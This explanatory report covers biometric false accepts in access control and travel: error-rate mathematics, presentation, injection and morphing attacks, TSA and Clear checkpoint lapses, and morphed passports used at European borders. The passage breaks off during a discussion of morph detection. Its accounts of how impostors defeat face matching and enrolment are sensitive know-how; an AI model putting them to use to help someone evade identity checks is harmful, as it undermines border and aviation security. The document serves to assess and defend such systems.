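# Biometric false accepts in access control and payment: documented harms and how exploitable deployed systems are

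## How a biometric check decides and how it can accept the wrong person

Biometric recognition means automatically recognising people by physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, fingerprint, iris or voice. Border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, employers to open doors, phone makers to unlock screens, and banks to approve payments and open accounts. A biometric check can wrongly reject the right person, who will usually try again or look for a member of staff. It can also produce a false accept, in which the whole system, including staff and procedures, accepts someone who is not the person claimed. Some false accepts are errors by the matching software, which is only one part of that system, while others happen when the software works as intended.

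### From enrolment to decision

*Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard from ISO/IEC, describes the general design of a biometric system. Every system begins with enrolment, when an organisation first records a person's biometric and ties it to an identity. A capture device takes a sample, such as a photograph. Software locates the face or finger in it, discards the rest and extracts features that are distinctive and repeatable. The system saves these features, or sometimes the sample itself, as the reference, which may be stored on the device, a smart card, a local server or in the cloud. When somebody later asks for access, the system captures a new sample, called the probe, processes it the same way and compares it with the reference.

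For faces, the features are stored as a template, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the network typically works on a small square image, often only 112 by 112 pixels. Pores and single hairs disappear at that size, as do many of the scars and moles that would let a human examiner tell identical twins apart. Identical twins make up about 0.4% of births in the United States and are a realistic source of false matches. A comparator then computes a single number, the similarity score, from two templates. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software declares a match.

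Unlike a PIN check, which has only right and wrong answers, a face check can only measure how similar two pictures are, because light, expression, head position and camera noise vary from one picture to the next. Somebody has to decide how similar the pictures must be for the system to accept them as the same person.

### The threshold and its price

Testers measure the two basic error rates by running the software on many pairs of samples whose owners they know. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), a unit of the contractor SAIC that tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, calls two samples from the same person a mated pair and samples from two different people a non-mated pair. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the software wrongly matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that it fails to match.

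Mated pairs (two samples from the same person) mostly score high and non-mated pairs (samples from different people) mostly score low, but the two sets of scores overlap. For example, a poor photograph of the right person can score below a good photograph of a lookalike. Non-mated pairs that score above the threshold are false matches, and mated pairs that score below it are false non-matches. Within the overlap, raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Changing the threshold therefore can't reduce both errors, but a better algorithm can, by separating the two sets of scores further.

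The best face recognition algorithms separate genuine users from impostors well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives figures to March 2026. With its threshold set for one false match in a million, the leading algorithm missed about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots, which are good photographs of people facing the camera. The best algorithm for searching mugshots missed about one person in 30 when matching kiosk pictures against visa photographs. An operator with one genuine user in 30 stuck at the barrier has an obvious reason to lower the threshold, and the advertised false match rate then no longer applies.

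A matching algorithm's error rate depends on its threshold, which the buyer may never have chosen. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had kept the default threshold of 80%, while the company's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with an unsafe default and little guidance is itself a danger, which seems fair.

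The FMR also measures single comparisons, while a person at a door may get several tries. ISO/IEC therefore defines a separate false accept rate, the share of whole verification transactions with a false claim that end in acceptance. If a lock allows five attempts, a stranger's chance of being accepted can be up to about five times the FMR.

### One claimed identity or many

Verification (one-to-one, or 1:1) compares a person with one claimed identity, such as the holder of a passport or the owner of a phone. Identification (one-to-many, or 1:N) searches for the person among N stored identities, together called the gallery. An airline that boards passengers by face, without boarding passes, searches a gallery of the people booked on that flight.

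A stranger who faces a gallery has N chances to resemble somebody. Suppose that each comparison produces a false match with a probability equal to the FMR, and that the comparisons are independent. The stranger stays out only if all N scores fall below the threshold, which happens with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches by people outside the gallery that nevertheless return somebody's identity. It follows that

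FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is roughly N times the FMR as long as the result is small. This is the binomial model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*; NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement laboratory. The table applies the formula to four gallery sizes.

| People in the gallery | Chance that a stranger matches somebody, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 | FMR needed to hold that chance at 1 in 3,333 |
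|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 420 | 0.04% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 42,000 | 4.1% | 1 in 140 million |
| 1,600,000 | 80% | 1 in 5.3 billion |

An FMR that is low enough for a phone is far too high for an unattended search of a national database. The operator of a large gallery has to raise the threshold, which makes the system miss more genuine users. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated aircraft boarding with galleries of 420 people and an airport checkpoint with a gallery of 42,000. In both cases they set the threshold so that about one stranger in 3,333 would match anyone in the gallery. For the algorithm that did best on the small galleries, with one stored photograph per traveller, the share of genuine travellers it missed rose from 0.13% to 0.61%. That is a modest rise for a gallery 100 times larger, and it explains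 why large galleries are practical.

Treating the comparisons as independent is only an approximation. A significant minority of search algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, and for those NIST relies on actual searches instead of the formula. Galleries also contain people who resemble one another, such as passengers on one flight, who often come from the same part of the world. Face algorithms tend to score two strangers of the same race, sex and age as more alike than two who differ in these traits.

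An impostor's chance of being accepted also depends on their goal. A stowaway can match any passenger, so every extra person in the gallery improves the odds. Someone who wants to fake a particular visa holder's departure has to match that one entry, and Grother and colleagues point out that this is harder to do by chance when the search uses no claimed identity. On a watch list, such as a casino's list of compulsive gamblers, the effects of the errors are reversed, so a false match stops an innocent visitor and a missed match lets a gambler in.

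### Five routes to a false accept

The FMR measures false matches caused by chance resemblance, which can happen without anyone intending it. During visits to airports in June 2019, one of the NIST researchers saw boarding cameras accidentally photograph airline staff standing near the gate, and the software matched them to passengers. A person who tries a stolen card or passport without a disguise also relies on chance resemblance, but a thief who has several documents will choose the one with the most similar face, which improves the odds.

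In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the sensor an artefact meant to deceive it, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. Success depends much less on luck, because the artefact imitates the person whose reference is in the system. Face images are easy to obtain. As Vemury (2022) puts it in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, a presentation for the Department of Homeland Security, "Face images are not secrets." Many systems therefore include presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection, which tries to tell a live person from an artefact.

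In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's, so there is no mask or screen in front of the lens to detect. The main international standard for testing PAD, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device, so a good result under it is not evidence that a system resists injection.

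If an enrolment or reference photograph is corrupted, the failure starts before the check is run. The best-known example is the morph, a single photograph blended from two people so that both may match it. Once an office has issued a document with a morph, later checks can admit the wrong person even when the face is undisguised, the camera works and the algorithm is unmodified. Clerical error can have the same effect. If a database holds a photograph under the wrong name, the software will match the person pictured to that name. A stricter threshold may stop some morphs, but it does not help when the stored picture shows the impostor.

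The remaining route is a fault in the surrounding software or procedure. Grother and colleagues describe an impostor who fails the face match at a boarding gate and appeals to the airline's staff. They think the staff will probably check the documents, glance at the face and let the person board. The algorithm's error statistics would not include this case, because the algorithm correctly rejected the impostor. A face recognition system contains a camera, a face detector, a quality check, PAD, a comparator, decision logic, a reference gallery and often a human adjudicator, and Vemury warns that components that work well alone may not work together as expected.

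### Measuring an attack

ISO/IEC defines the error rates used in PAD tests. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attack presentations, all using the same kind of artefact, that the PAD subsystem wrongly classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine presentations that it wrongly classifies as attacks. The two rates trade off much as FMR and FNMR do, so a strict PAD setting annoys honest users by rejecting more of their genuine presentations.

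Neither is the success rate of an attack. To get in as somebody else, an attacker has to pass PAD and also match the victim's reference. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which older documents call the impostor attack presentation match rate, measures that full result: the share of impostor attacks with one kind of artefact that the complete verification system accepts. Where the system requires both tests,

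IAPAR = APCER × (share of the attacks passing PAD that also match)

Suppose, hypothetically, that PAD passes 20 of 100 presentations of an artefact, and 5 of those 20 also match the victim. The APCER is then 20% and the IAPAR is 5%. For the same set of presentations, the attacker's success rate cannot exceed the APCER. How far below the APCER it falls depends on how well the artefact reproduces the victim, which a PAD score does not measure.

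These definitions apply to one kind of artefact at a time because an average across kinds can be misleading. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested against ten kinds of artefact. One system detects nine kinds every time and the tenth never, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The other detects 85% of artefacts of every kind. The first system is less secure despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth kind can use it every time. If something else keeps attackers from using the tenth kind, the first system is more secure. This is why testers must analyse each kind separately, and why the practice is to quote the rate for the most successful kind within a given level of attacker skill and resources.

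Even that figure is hard to generalise beyond the test that produced it. Unlike a sample of people, a sample of artefacts cannot be representative, because it cannot include those that attackers have yet to make. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC considers it easy to define tens of thousands of kinds. The tester's skill also affects the result, and a small change in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. An APCER above zero proves that an artefact of that kind can work, whereas zero means only that this tester did not succeed with those artefacts.

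### A worked example

In an invented example, a system performs 1,000,000 checks, 100 on impostors and the rest on genuine users. Its false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000.

If all 100 impostors simply present their own faces, the expected number who pass is 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001. The operator would expect one false accept per thousand such batches, or 100,000 checks.

If 20 of the 100 instead use an attack with an IAPAR of 5%, the expected number of successes among them is 20 × 0.05, or 1. The 80 who rely on luck add 0.0008. The total is about a thousand times higher than if all 100 relied on luck, although the FMR has not changed. Cutting the FMR to 1 in 1,000,000 would remove most of the 0.0008 but leave the 1, unless the stricter threshold also stopped some of the attacks. The advertised FMR is therefore a poor guide to exposure to deliberate attack.

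If the software in this example also wrongly rejects one genuine user in 500, about 2,000 honest people go to a staffed desk, and about 99 rejected impostors may join them. If the staff accept one impostor in a hundred, they add roughly one more false accept, as many as the attack produced.

The number of false accepts depends mainly on how many impostors there are and which method they choose. Grother and colleagues translate their false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 3,333 into about one mismatch every eight flights of 420 passengers. That calculation assumes that no passenger is in the gallery, when nearly all of them are. Chance matches among the few who are not would be far rarer than one every eight flights. The attack rate, by contrast, is easy to underestimate, because people who discover a method that works will use it more often, so the 20 in the example would rise.

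### What a test can predict

Testers distinguish three kinds of evaluation, and the numbers in a brochure usually come from the one furthest from the door.

A technology evaluation runs one component, usually the matching algorithm, on stored samples. It is easy to repeat and can be very large. NIST computes false match rates from over a billion pairs of images, because measuring very rare errors requires that many. This makes it the right tool for ranking algorithms and tracking their progress. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory compares it to timing Formula 1 cars on a test track, which tells a driver little about how a sedan performs in town. Since the test starts from captured images, it cannot show that a camera fails to find darker-skinned faces. The images also become outdated. When travellers began wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, the usual test sets no longer resembled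 the people at the airport. The test also leaves out the staff who use the system. *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a Policing Project brief for US legislators, treats that omission as decisive for police searches, where an officer reviews the results.

A scenario evaluation sends volunteers through the full system, including the camera, in a mock-up of its intended setting. This catches failures of capture, confusing instructions and bad combinations of camera and algorithm. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory reports that its own scenario tests predict the errors that later appear in the field. The laboratory has an interest in this claim, because it specialises in such tests and argues for making them compulsory, but its reasoning is sound. These tests typically use only hundreds of volunteers, and 500 people form just 124,750 different pairs, so a system with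 a false match rate of one in a million would most likely produce no false matches. A scenario test can show that a system is usable and that genuine users get through. It can also rule out a high false match rate, but it can hardly confirm a very low one.

An operational evaluation measures the installed system with its real users. It offers the most direct evidence of performance and can show how many people the system rejects, how long they wait and how often staff step in. False accepts are harder to measure because the operator usually has no independent proof of who an accepted person was, and a successful impostor leaves the same record as a genuine user. NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, a set of slides on the testing standards, notes that a false accept rate requires additional observations or controls to establish whether each claim was legitimate.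 Few operators have these, so a log with no known false accepts is weak evidence that none occurred.

None of the three, as ISO/IEC frames them, includes people who deliberately try to defeat the system, because its performance standard explicitly excludes them. Measuring exposure to attack requires a separate test of the system in question. According to Grother and colleagues, either testers can attack the live installation, with permission, or a laboratory can run controlled trials on identical equipment. Both methods require artefacts that the testers can define and reproduce, and the laboratory also needs access to the operator's own matching engine.

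## Face matching at United States airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at American airports. For most of its history, an officer compared each traveller's face with the photo on their driving licence or passport. Software now does much of this comparison. Clear, a private company, has also sold its members a way to skip the officer's check, and in 2022 a man with a false identity got through its lane.

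### What an impostor gains

TSA vets passengers by name before they reach the airport. Airlines send it each passenger's name, date of birth and sex, which its Secure Flight programme compares with government watch lists. The result determines whether the passenger may fly and how thoroughly officers will search them. This vetting works only if the person at the checkpoint is the person TSA vetted, which the identity check is meant to confirm.

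A false accept breaks that connection, so someone on the no-fly list could travel under a name that is not on it, and someone marked for a closer search could get the ordinary one. The X-ray machine and the body scanner work the same way whatever name is on the boarding pass, so a false accept does not by itself get a weapon onto an aircraft. An impostor who carries nothing dangerous flies under another name, which helps a fugitive but poses a limited threat to the other passengers.

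The layers are not fully independent, however. Members of TSA PreCheck, whose backgrounds the agency has checked in advance, go through lighter physical screening, so an impostor who passes as a member does too.

### Document readers and touchless lanes

TSA's ordinary checkpoint camera performs a 1:1 comparison. It is part of CAT-2, a document reader that is the second version of the agency's Credential Authentication Technology. The reader checks the document's security features, extracts the photograph and looks up the traveller's flight and vetting status. The camera takes a live picture, software compares it with the document photograph, and the result appears on the officer's screen. The officer still decides whether the traveller may proceed. Travellers can decline the picture, and the officer then compares face and document by eye.

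Some PreCheck lanes instead use a 1:N search, called Touchless ID. Members who opt in do not normally have to show a document. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) prepares a gallery of passport photographs and similar government pictures of participants who are due to fly. At the lane, CBP's matching service searches that gallery for the traveller's face, and a match brings up the person's name and vetting status. Because the software supplies the identity, a wrong match can identify a traveller as someone they never claimed to be.

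Descriptions of how widely TSA uses these cameras often confuse the two systems. One explainer for travellers said CAT-2 cameras were at 65 airports, but according to *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026), that is the count for Touchless ID. CAT-2 cameras, which do 1:1 matching, are at hundreds of airports. The same explainer credited the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, with a finding that staff tell only 1% of passengers that they may decline, but according to van der Velde, that number comes from an advocacy group's survey. Refusals affect accuracy as well as privacy, because an officer then makes the comparison by eye.

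Touchless ID also depends on the airline. *Every airport with TSA PreCheck Touchless ID* (Cudahy, 2026) lists the participating carriers and airports.

TSA has also begun to install automatic gates, or eGates, where passengers complete the identity check themselves. ABC News reported in June 2026 that three major airports had them for passengers with PreCheck or Touchless ID (*New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time*). A trial at Newark followed in the first days of September (Cudahy, 2026, *TSA brings new 'e-gates' to Newark*). Liang (2026) describes the gates as part of a broader expansion that includes wider acceptance of driving licences stored on phones (*TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*).

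### What the error rates mean

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, published a staff report on TSA's face matching in May 2025. According to press accounts of the report, the false positive rate was under 1 in 100,000 for the 1:1 readers and about 3 in 1,000 for the 1:N lanes.

The first figure is a false match rate, so it applies only to people who present somebody else's document. Multiplying it by all of the roughly 2.5 million people TSA screens on an average day would wrongly give up to 25 false accepts daily. If 50 people a day each presented a randomly chosen stranger's licence, the expected number of false matches would be at most 0.0005. Nobody knows how many people try this, and those who do are unlikely to choose the licence at random.

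The 1:N figure is about 300 times higher, but gallery size could explain the difference. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison, searching a gallery of 300 people would produce a false match in about 0.3% of searches. With 42,000 people in the gallery, the software would need a rate of about 1 in 14 million per comparison to keep the same 0.3% rate. An excellent algorithm searching a large gallery could therefore have the same rate as a mediocre one searching a small gallery.

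Ordinary checkpoint records cannot supply either rate. A trial with 500 volunteers could not establish the 1:1 figure, because at 1 in 100,000 it would produce only about one false match, too few to distinguish that rate from one twice as high. Measuring a rate this low requires a test on a large set of stored images, which leaves out the officer.

NIST's simulations of paperless travel, by Grother and colleagues, allowed 1:N algorithms to falsely match at most one stranger in 3,333, a limit ten times stricter than the 3 in 1,000 reported for TSA's lanes. Even so, the algorithm that did best on the smaller galleries missed about one passenger for every two flights of 420 people. At the simulated checkpoint, if all 42,000 people in the gallery passed through in a day, staff would have to identify about 256 of them by other means. Accuracy improved when the gallery held several earlier photographs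 of each traveller. These results, too, come from stored images, so they show that a strict threshold is practical but not which threshold TSA uses.

TSA has not published a direct comparison between its cameras and its own officers. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the cameras replace or assist the officers' check, and their value depends on how good that check was. A useful trial would send people through checkpoints with and without the cameras, carrying documents that belong to people who look like them, as a real impostor would. It would also record what officers do when the software reports a mismatch, since they can still let the traveller through.

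### How officers compare

Research on other officials suggests that the old check was weak. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in person. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. In another test, they were no more accurate than students, and longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones. Some individuals were very accurate, so the researchers recommended selecting staff for this ability instead of relying on training.

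| Who or what decides | Wrong people accepted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TSA document reader (1:1) | under 0.001% | A face compared with one other person's photograph |
| TSA touchless lane (1:N) | about 0.3% | A face searched against a whole gallery |
| NIST simulations (1:N) | 0.03%, fixed in advance by the threshold | A traveller who is not in the gallery |
| Australian passport officers, by eye | 14% | A person standing beside somebody else's photograph |

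The rows are not directly comparable. The 1:1 figure for software is an average over many pairs of strangers, most of whom look nothing alike, while an impostor with a choice of documents will pick a good likeness. Even if this choice made the software's error rate a hundred times worse, raising it to 1 in 1,000, the officers' 14% would still be 140 times higher. The software is probably better at comparing two faces, though nobody has measured by how much at a TSA checkpoint.

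TSA's officers may do worse than the Australians in the experiment because they work quickly, in front of a queue, and may go for months without meeting an impostor, whereas volunteers in an experiment expect some of the photographs to be wrong. But they may do better because they can ask a question, inspect the document or notice that somebody is nervous.

The officer's accuracy still matters where there is a camera. Suppose that one impostor in ten faces an officer who has no result from the software, because the machine is out of order or the traveller has declined the picture. If the officer accepts 14% of them, 1.4% of all impostors get through this way. That is more than a thousand times the share that the 1:1 software would accept through chance resemblance at its reported rate, so improving the algorithm further would barely reduce the total share of impostors who get through.

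The best-known successes of face matching at an American airport come from the border, where CBP compares arriving travellers with their passports. CBP introduced the technology at Washington Dulles in August 2018. On the third day, the system reported a mismatch for a man who had arrived from São Paulo with a French passport, and a search revealed a Congolese identity card in his shoe. CBP announced its third impostor within about 40 days. These cases show that people try to enter on other people's passports and that software can help officers catch them. They do not give a detection rate, because CBP could count only the impostors it caught, and they do not show that officers would have missed all three without the software.

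A face matching algorithm can have an excellent false match rate and still confuse most identical twins, because a test that pairs people at random will almost never pair someone with their own twin. A threshold strict enough to separate twins would reject many genuine travellers, since two pictures of one person taken years apart can differ more than pictures of two twins taken on the same day. In a 1:1 check, the weakness matters only when one twin presents the other's document. In a touchless lane, the software could also confuse innocent twins, for example when one is in the day's gallery and the other is not. Officers comparing faces by eye have much the same difficulty. Fingerprints and irises differ between identical twins, so a system that reads those can tell them apart.

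### Clear's lane and the man at Reagan National

Clear relied on fingerprints and irises when its troubles began. It checked a customer's identity once, at enrolment, and recorded their biometrics. At the airport, members scanned their eyes or fingerprints at a kiosk, and staff then escorted them to the front of the screening line (TravelPulse, *Security Breach Could Slow Down Passengers Traveling With CLEAR*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), members did not have to show TSA an identity card because Clear had already vetted them under the agency's requirements. They still went through physical screening. By 2023 Clear operated at roughly 50 airports.

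In July 2022 a man went through Clear's lane at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, under a false identity. CBS News reported in *TSA probes Clear after it let through a passenger carrying ammo* that TSA stopped him because he was carrying ammunition, and that his false identity was discovered only later. Most public information about the incident comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied partly on unnamed sources and was repeated by other outlets. One of those outlets, Best Life, said Clear had enrolled the man manually in Birmingham, Alabama.

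The kiosk may have worked correctly. If Clear recorded the man's own irises or fingerprints under somebody else's name, each later scan would match him to his own biometrics, and no test of the kiosk's false match rate would reveal the error. Someone enrolled under a false name can also keep using the lane until somebody discovers the mistake, whereas an impostor who deceives an officer has to do it again on the next trip.

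The identity check failed, but a separate layer of security, the scan of the man's belongings, found the ammunition. View from the Wing, in *We Finally Know Why The TSA Is Cracking Down On CLEAR*, stresses that the ammunition had nothing to do with his identity and that nobody had suggested he meant any harm. That is a fair defence against the more alarming headlines, but the false name was discovered only because of an unrelated offence. If he had packed no ammunition, he would probably have boarded, and Clear's records would have shown a normal trip by a member.

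### 49,000 overruled warnings

TSA then investigated how Clear had enrolled its other customers. According to One Mile at a Time's *TSA Raises Major CLEAR Security Concerns*, the agency found that Clear had enrolled almost 49,000 people, roughly 1% of its users, even though its face recognition software had flagged them as non-matches. Clear's procedure allowed employees to verify such people by hand. Some enrolment pictures were blurry or showed only chins and foreheads, and in others a surgical mask or hood hid part of the face.

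Nearly all of these 49,000 people may have been who they said they were. Face recognition software often fails to match a bad photograph of the right person, and these photographs were very bad.

A hypothetical example shows why the overrides were still dangerous. Suppose 5 million people enrol, 100 of them are impostors, and the software flags every impostor along with 1% of the genuine customers. Staff would then have about 50,100 flags to review, and only about one in 500 would be for an impostor. An employee who approved everyone flagged without looking would be right 99.8% of the time but would enrol all 100 impostors. That employee would learn from daily experience that the flags are nearly always wrong. Staff who compared faces as accurately as White's passport officers would still enrol 14 of the 100 impostors.

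Human review is useful only if the reviewer has better information than the software had, and a picture of a forehead provides hardly any. The obvious remedy is another photograph, which takes the customer a minute and would clear most false alarms before anyone had to make a judgement.

In two further lapses, in January and March 2023, people who were not enrolled in Clear got through its expedited service without an identity check, according to *Details Emerge of Other Airport Incidents that Forced Changes to CLEAR*, a Travel Market Report article citing Politico. One had no ticket and used a boarding pass taken from the rubbish, and the other had a boarding pass for a different airport. Neither reportedly boarded a flight. The weakness was the escort procedure, since staff let both people through without any biometric matching.

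Clear called the July 2022 incident "the result of human error that the company addressed immediately". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) recalled that Clear also blamed employees, not its technology, for the unauthorised passengers who brought it under scrutiny in Congress. This is largely right about the software, which flagged the 49,000 cases that employees then overruled. It is a weaker defence of the company, because Clear designed the procedure that let employees overrule the flags, and an error repeated up to 49,000 times looks more like a policy than a mistake. TSA had also agreed to rely on the whole service, including the staff.

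TSA responded by resuming part of the identity checking it had delegated to Clear. It increased the number of random identity checks on Clear's customers after the July 2022 incident and subjected more of them to additional scrutiny from July 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Travel Market Report's *TSA Pushed to Screen CLEAR Members After Man Used False Identity* quotes Bloomberg's description of a "high-stakes face-off" between the agency and the company. The visible inconvenience fell mainly on honest members, who were paying $189 a year largely to avoid queues and document checks. More of them now had to take out their identity cards. None of the three publicly reported lapses led to an injury or an attack.

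### From kiosks to gates

In August 2025 Clear and TSA began a pilot of eGates at three major airports, ahead of a national rollout and the crowds expected for the 2026 World Cup (Axios, *CLEAR, TSA to test biometric "eGates" at major airports*, 2025). Clear members who pass through a gate go to physical screening without stopping at the officer's podium. A year later the gates had reached 50 airports (Burt, *Clear revenue, subscribers up, biometric eGates reach 50 airports*, 2026). By 4 November 2026 they were at 53, and the company planned to nearly complete the rollout by the end of the year (Cudahy, *Clear expands security e-gates to 53 airports nationally*, 2026).

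The division of labour between Clear and TSA has changed since 2022. The gate compares the Clear member's live face with identity documents and the boarding pass, according to One Mile at a Time's *CLEAR Launches Biometric eGates At Airports, In Partnership With TSA* (2025). Clear sends TSA the live photograph, the boarding pass and the identity photograph used for enrolment. TSA does the security vetting and triggers the gate. Clear has no access to the watch lists, cannot override TSA's decision and does not open gates by hand. TSA also stated in a press release that it still identifies and vets the passengers while Clear operates the gates.

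A Clear spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the gates were unrelated to the earlier problems, but their design addresses many of them. The old kiosk checked whether the traveller was the person Clear had enrolled, while the gate compares the traveller with the photograph on the identity document. Someone who enrolled with another person's document should therefore fail on every trip, if the photograph is usable. A boarding pass from another airport should fail TSA's vetting, and a physical barrier makes it harder to walk through unchecked, though two people may still try to pass together.

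Face matching also cannot detect a fraudulent document that carries the impostor's own face, or a photograph blended from two people. The change from irises and fingerprints to faces means the system can no longer tell identical twins apart. Because no officer looks at each traveller, the gate also depends more on presentation attack detection, whose quality varies widely between products in government tests.

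Some genuine members will also fail at the gates, and whoever decides whether to let them through will see the same kind of warnings as the enrolment staff did, most of them false. Because Clear's employees can no longer override the result, the decision should fall to TSA, which sells no memberships and has less reason to let people through without proper checks.

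## Blended passport photographs at automated border gates

Automated passport gates at national borders, much like Clear's gates, compare a traveller's face with the photograph on an identity document. Many countries still let passport applicants supply this photograph themselves, on paper or as a file, so an applicant can submit a morph, a photograph blended from two people.

### One genuine passport, two travellers

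The fraud needs someone who is entitled to a passport and willing to share it. This person applies in their own name with a photograph that also resembles an accomplice. The official at the counter sees an acceptable likeness and issues the passport. The name, paper and chip are all genuine, so inspecting the document reveals no forgery. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), the guidance NIST published that August, calls the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document.

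The accomplice then takes the passport to a gate, which compares the stored photograph with a live picture. The stored photograph resembles the accomplice, so the gate opens. Any watch-list check on the name in the passport covers the applicant, not the accomplice. The rightful holder can later use the same passport, and the gate will correctly accept them.

The accomplice's trip is a false accept even though the matching software has worked as designed. The false match rate (FMR) doesn't measure this risk, because it comes from comparing ordinary photographs of different people. Matteo Ferrara, who helped first describe the problem, put the usual FMR for border gates at 0.1% in a written answer at a conference run by NIST (2022). In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested four published face recognition algorithms on morphs at the same FMR. The algorithms accepted 71%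 to 99% of the comparisons, depending on the algorithm and the kind of morph. These were research algorithms with thresholds tuned on a standard research set of photographs, so a commercial gate could do better or worse.

NIST's tests of commercial software give little reason to expect much better. Mei Ngan, who runs NIST's morph evaluation, presented graphs for five leading developers at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, their algorithms had become far less likely to reject the right person, but their resistance to morphs had improved little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. But early research by Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna suggests that face recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, though the morphs are also evolving, according to Biometric Update's report from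 the same workshop, *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

A stricter threshold helps only a little, because a morph can score about as high as a genuine passport photograph that is several years old. Ngan hopes that developers who learn to separate identical twins will also solve the morphing problem. That hope is reasonable, because both tasks require software to tell apart two faces that current matchers score as nearly the same.

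### From art project to smuggling service

Ngan and Grother credit *The Magic Passport*, a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, with the first description of morphing in the academic literature. The paper showed that one photograph blended from two faces could get both people past automated and human checks. Artists had tried something similar in 2010, when 12 members of the Czech group Ztohoven merged their identity card pictures and lived as one another, according to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*.

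The best-known demonstration came in 2018, when a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a local government office in Berlin with a photograph that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. The office issued the passport. The German interior ministry told Vice that this was a one-off and did not undermine the country's passports, since nobody had manipulated photographs systematically. The case shows that a blended photograph could get past a German passport office. Mogherini was not involved and never tried to use the passport, so it is not known whether it would have worked for her at a border.

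In September 2021 the Slovenian police reported that airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. *Morphing Attack Detection*, a set of slides by the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch (2023), describes the scheme as a professional service for Albanian citizens who wanted to reach Canada by way of Vienna and Warsaw.

Busch's slides describe the Albanians as applying for Slovenian passports, but according to the Slovenian police, the passports belonged to Slovenian citizens. Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police presented the cases at NIST's 2022 conference and answered questions in writing. In those answers, which NIST published, he wrote that a crime group looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled its customers. He also wrote that the police had confirmed that every case involved a morphed photo and had identified both the owners and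 the users of the passports.

Investigators also obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints stored in the chips matched the real owner's, which helped to prosecute the owner. A fingerprint check at the border would probably have exposed the other traveller, because the group had altered only the photograph. Ngan and Grother recommend checking fingerprints or irises wherever a passport stores them, since officials usually collect them in person.

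The documented harm is therefore that people travelled under borrowed identities, and the clearest documented harm to an individual was to a passport owner who faced prosecution. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate worries that morphing will also help labour crime, modern slavery and terrorism. That is a reasonable concern about what an undetected traveller might do, but the Slovenian cases are about migration.

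### How little anyone knows about prevalence

Nobody knows how many passports contain a morph. Busch, asked how often the fraud happens, said, "It is impossible to answer." Ngan and Grother also call the prevalence unknown. They note that traditional border and immigration work uncovered the cases found so far, which means that morph-detection software did not.

Two surveys have tried to count morphs, and their results disagree. The European research project iMARS asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities and police forces. *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* (Biometric Update, 2024) reports that about half had never found a morph and the others had found between one and five, most of them by eye. Some of these agencies had recorded more than a hundred cases of other image manipulation. The Slovenian police alone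 had reported more than 40 morphs, so the survey must have missed them or counted differently.

The other survey polled people attending a NIST conference. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* (2025) reported that ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six said they had seen at least 50. Those answers add up to over 2,300 incidents, but colleagues may have counted the same ones, and people who attend such a conference are more likely than most to work where morphs turn up. The iMARS result is the better guide to what passport and border agencies have noticed, though neither survey can include morphs that nobody noticed.

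### Detection from one photograph or two

Software can look for morphs in two ways. Single-image detection searches the suspect photograph alone for traces that morphing software tends to leave. A passport office handling a first application usually has only that photograph to examine. Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as the live picture from a gate. It typically uses face recognition to look for differences in identity, so it depends less on how the morph was made.

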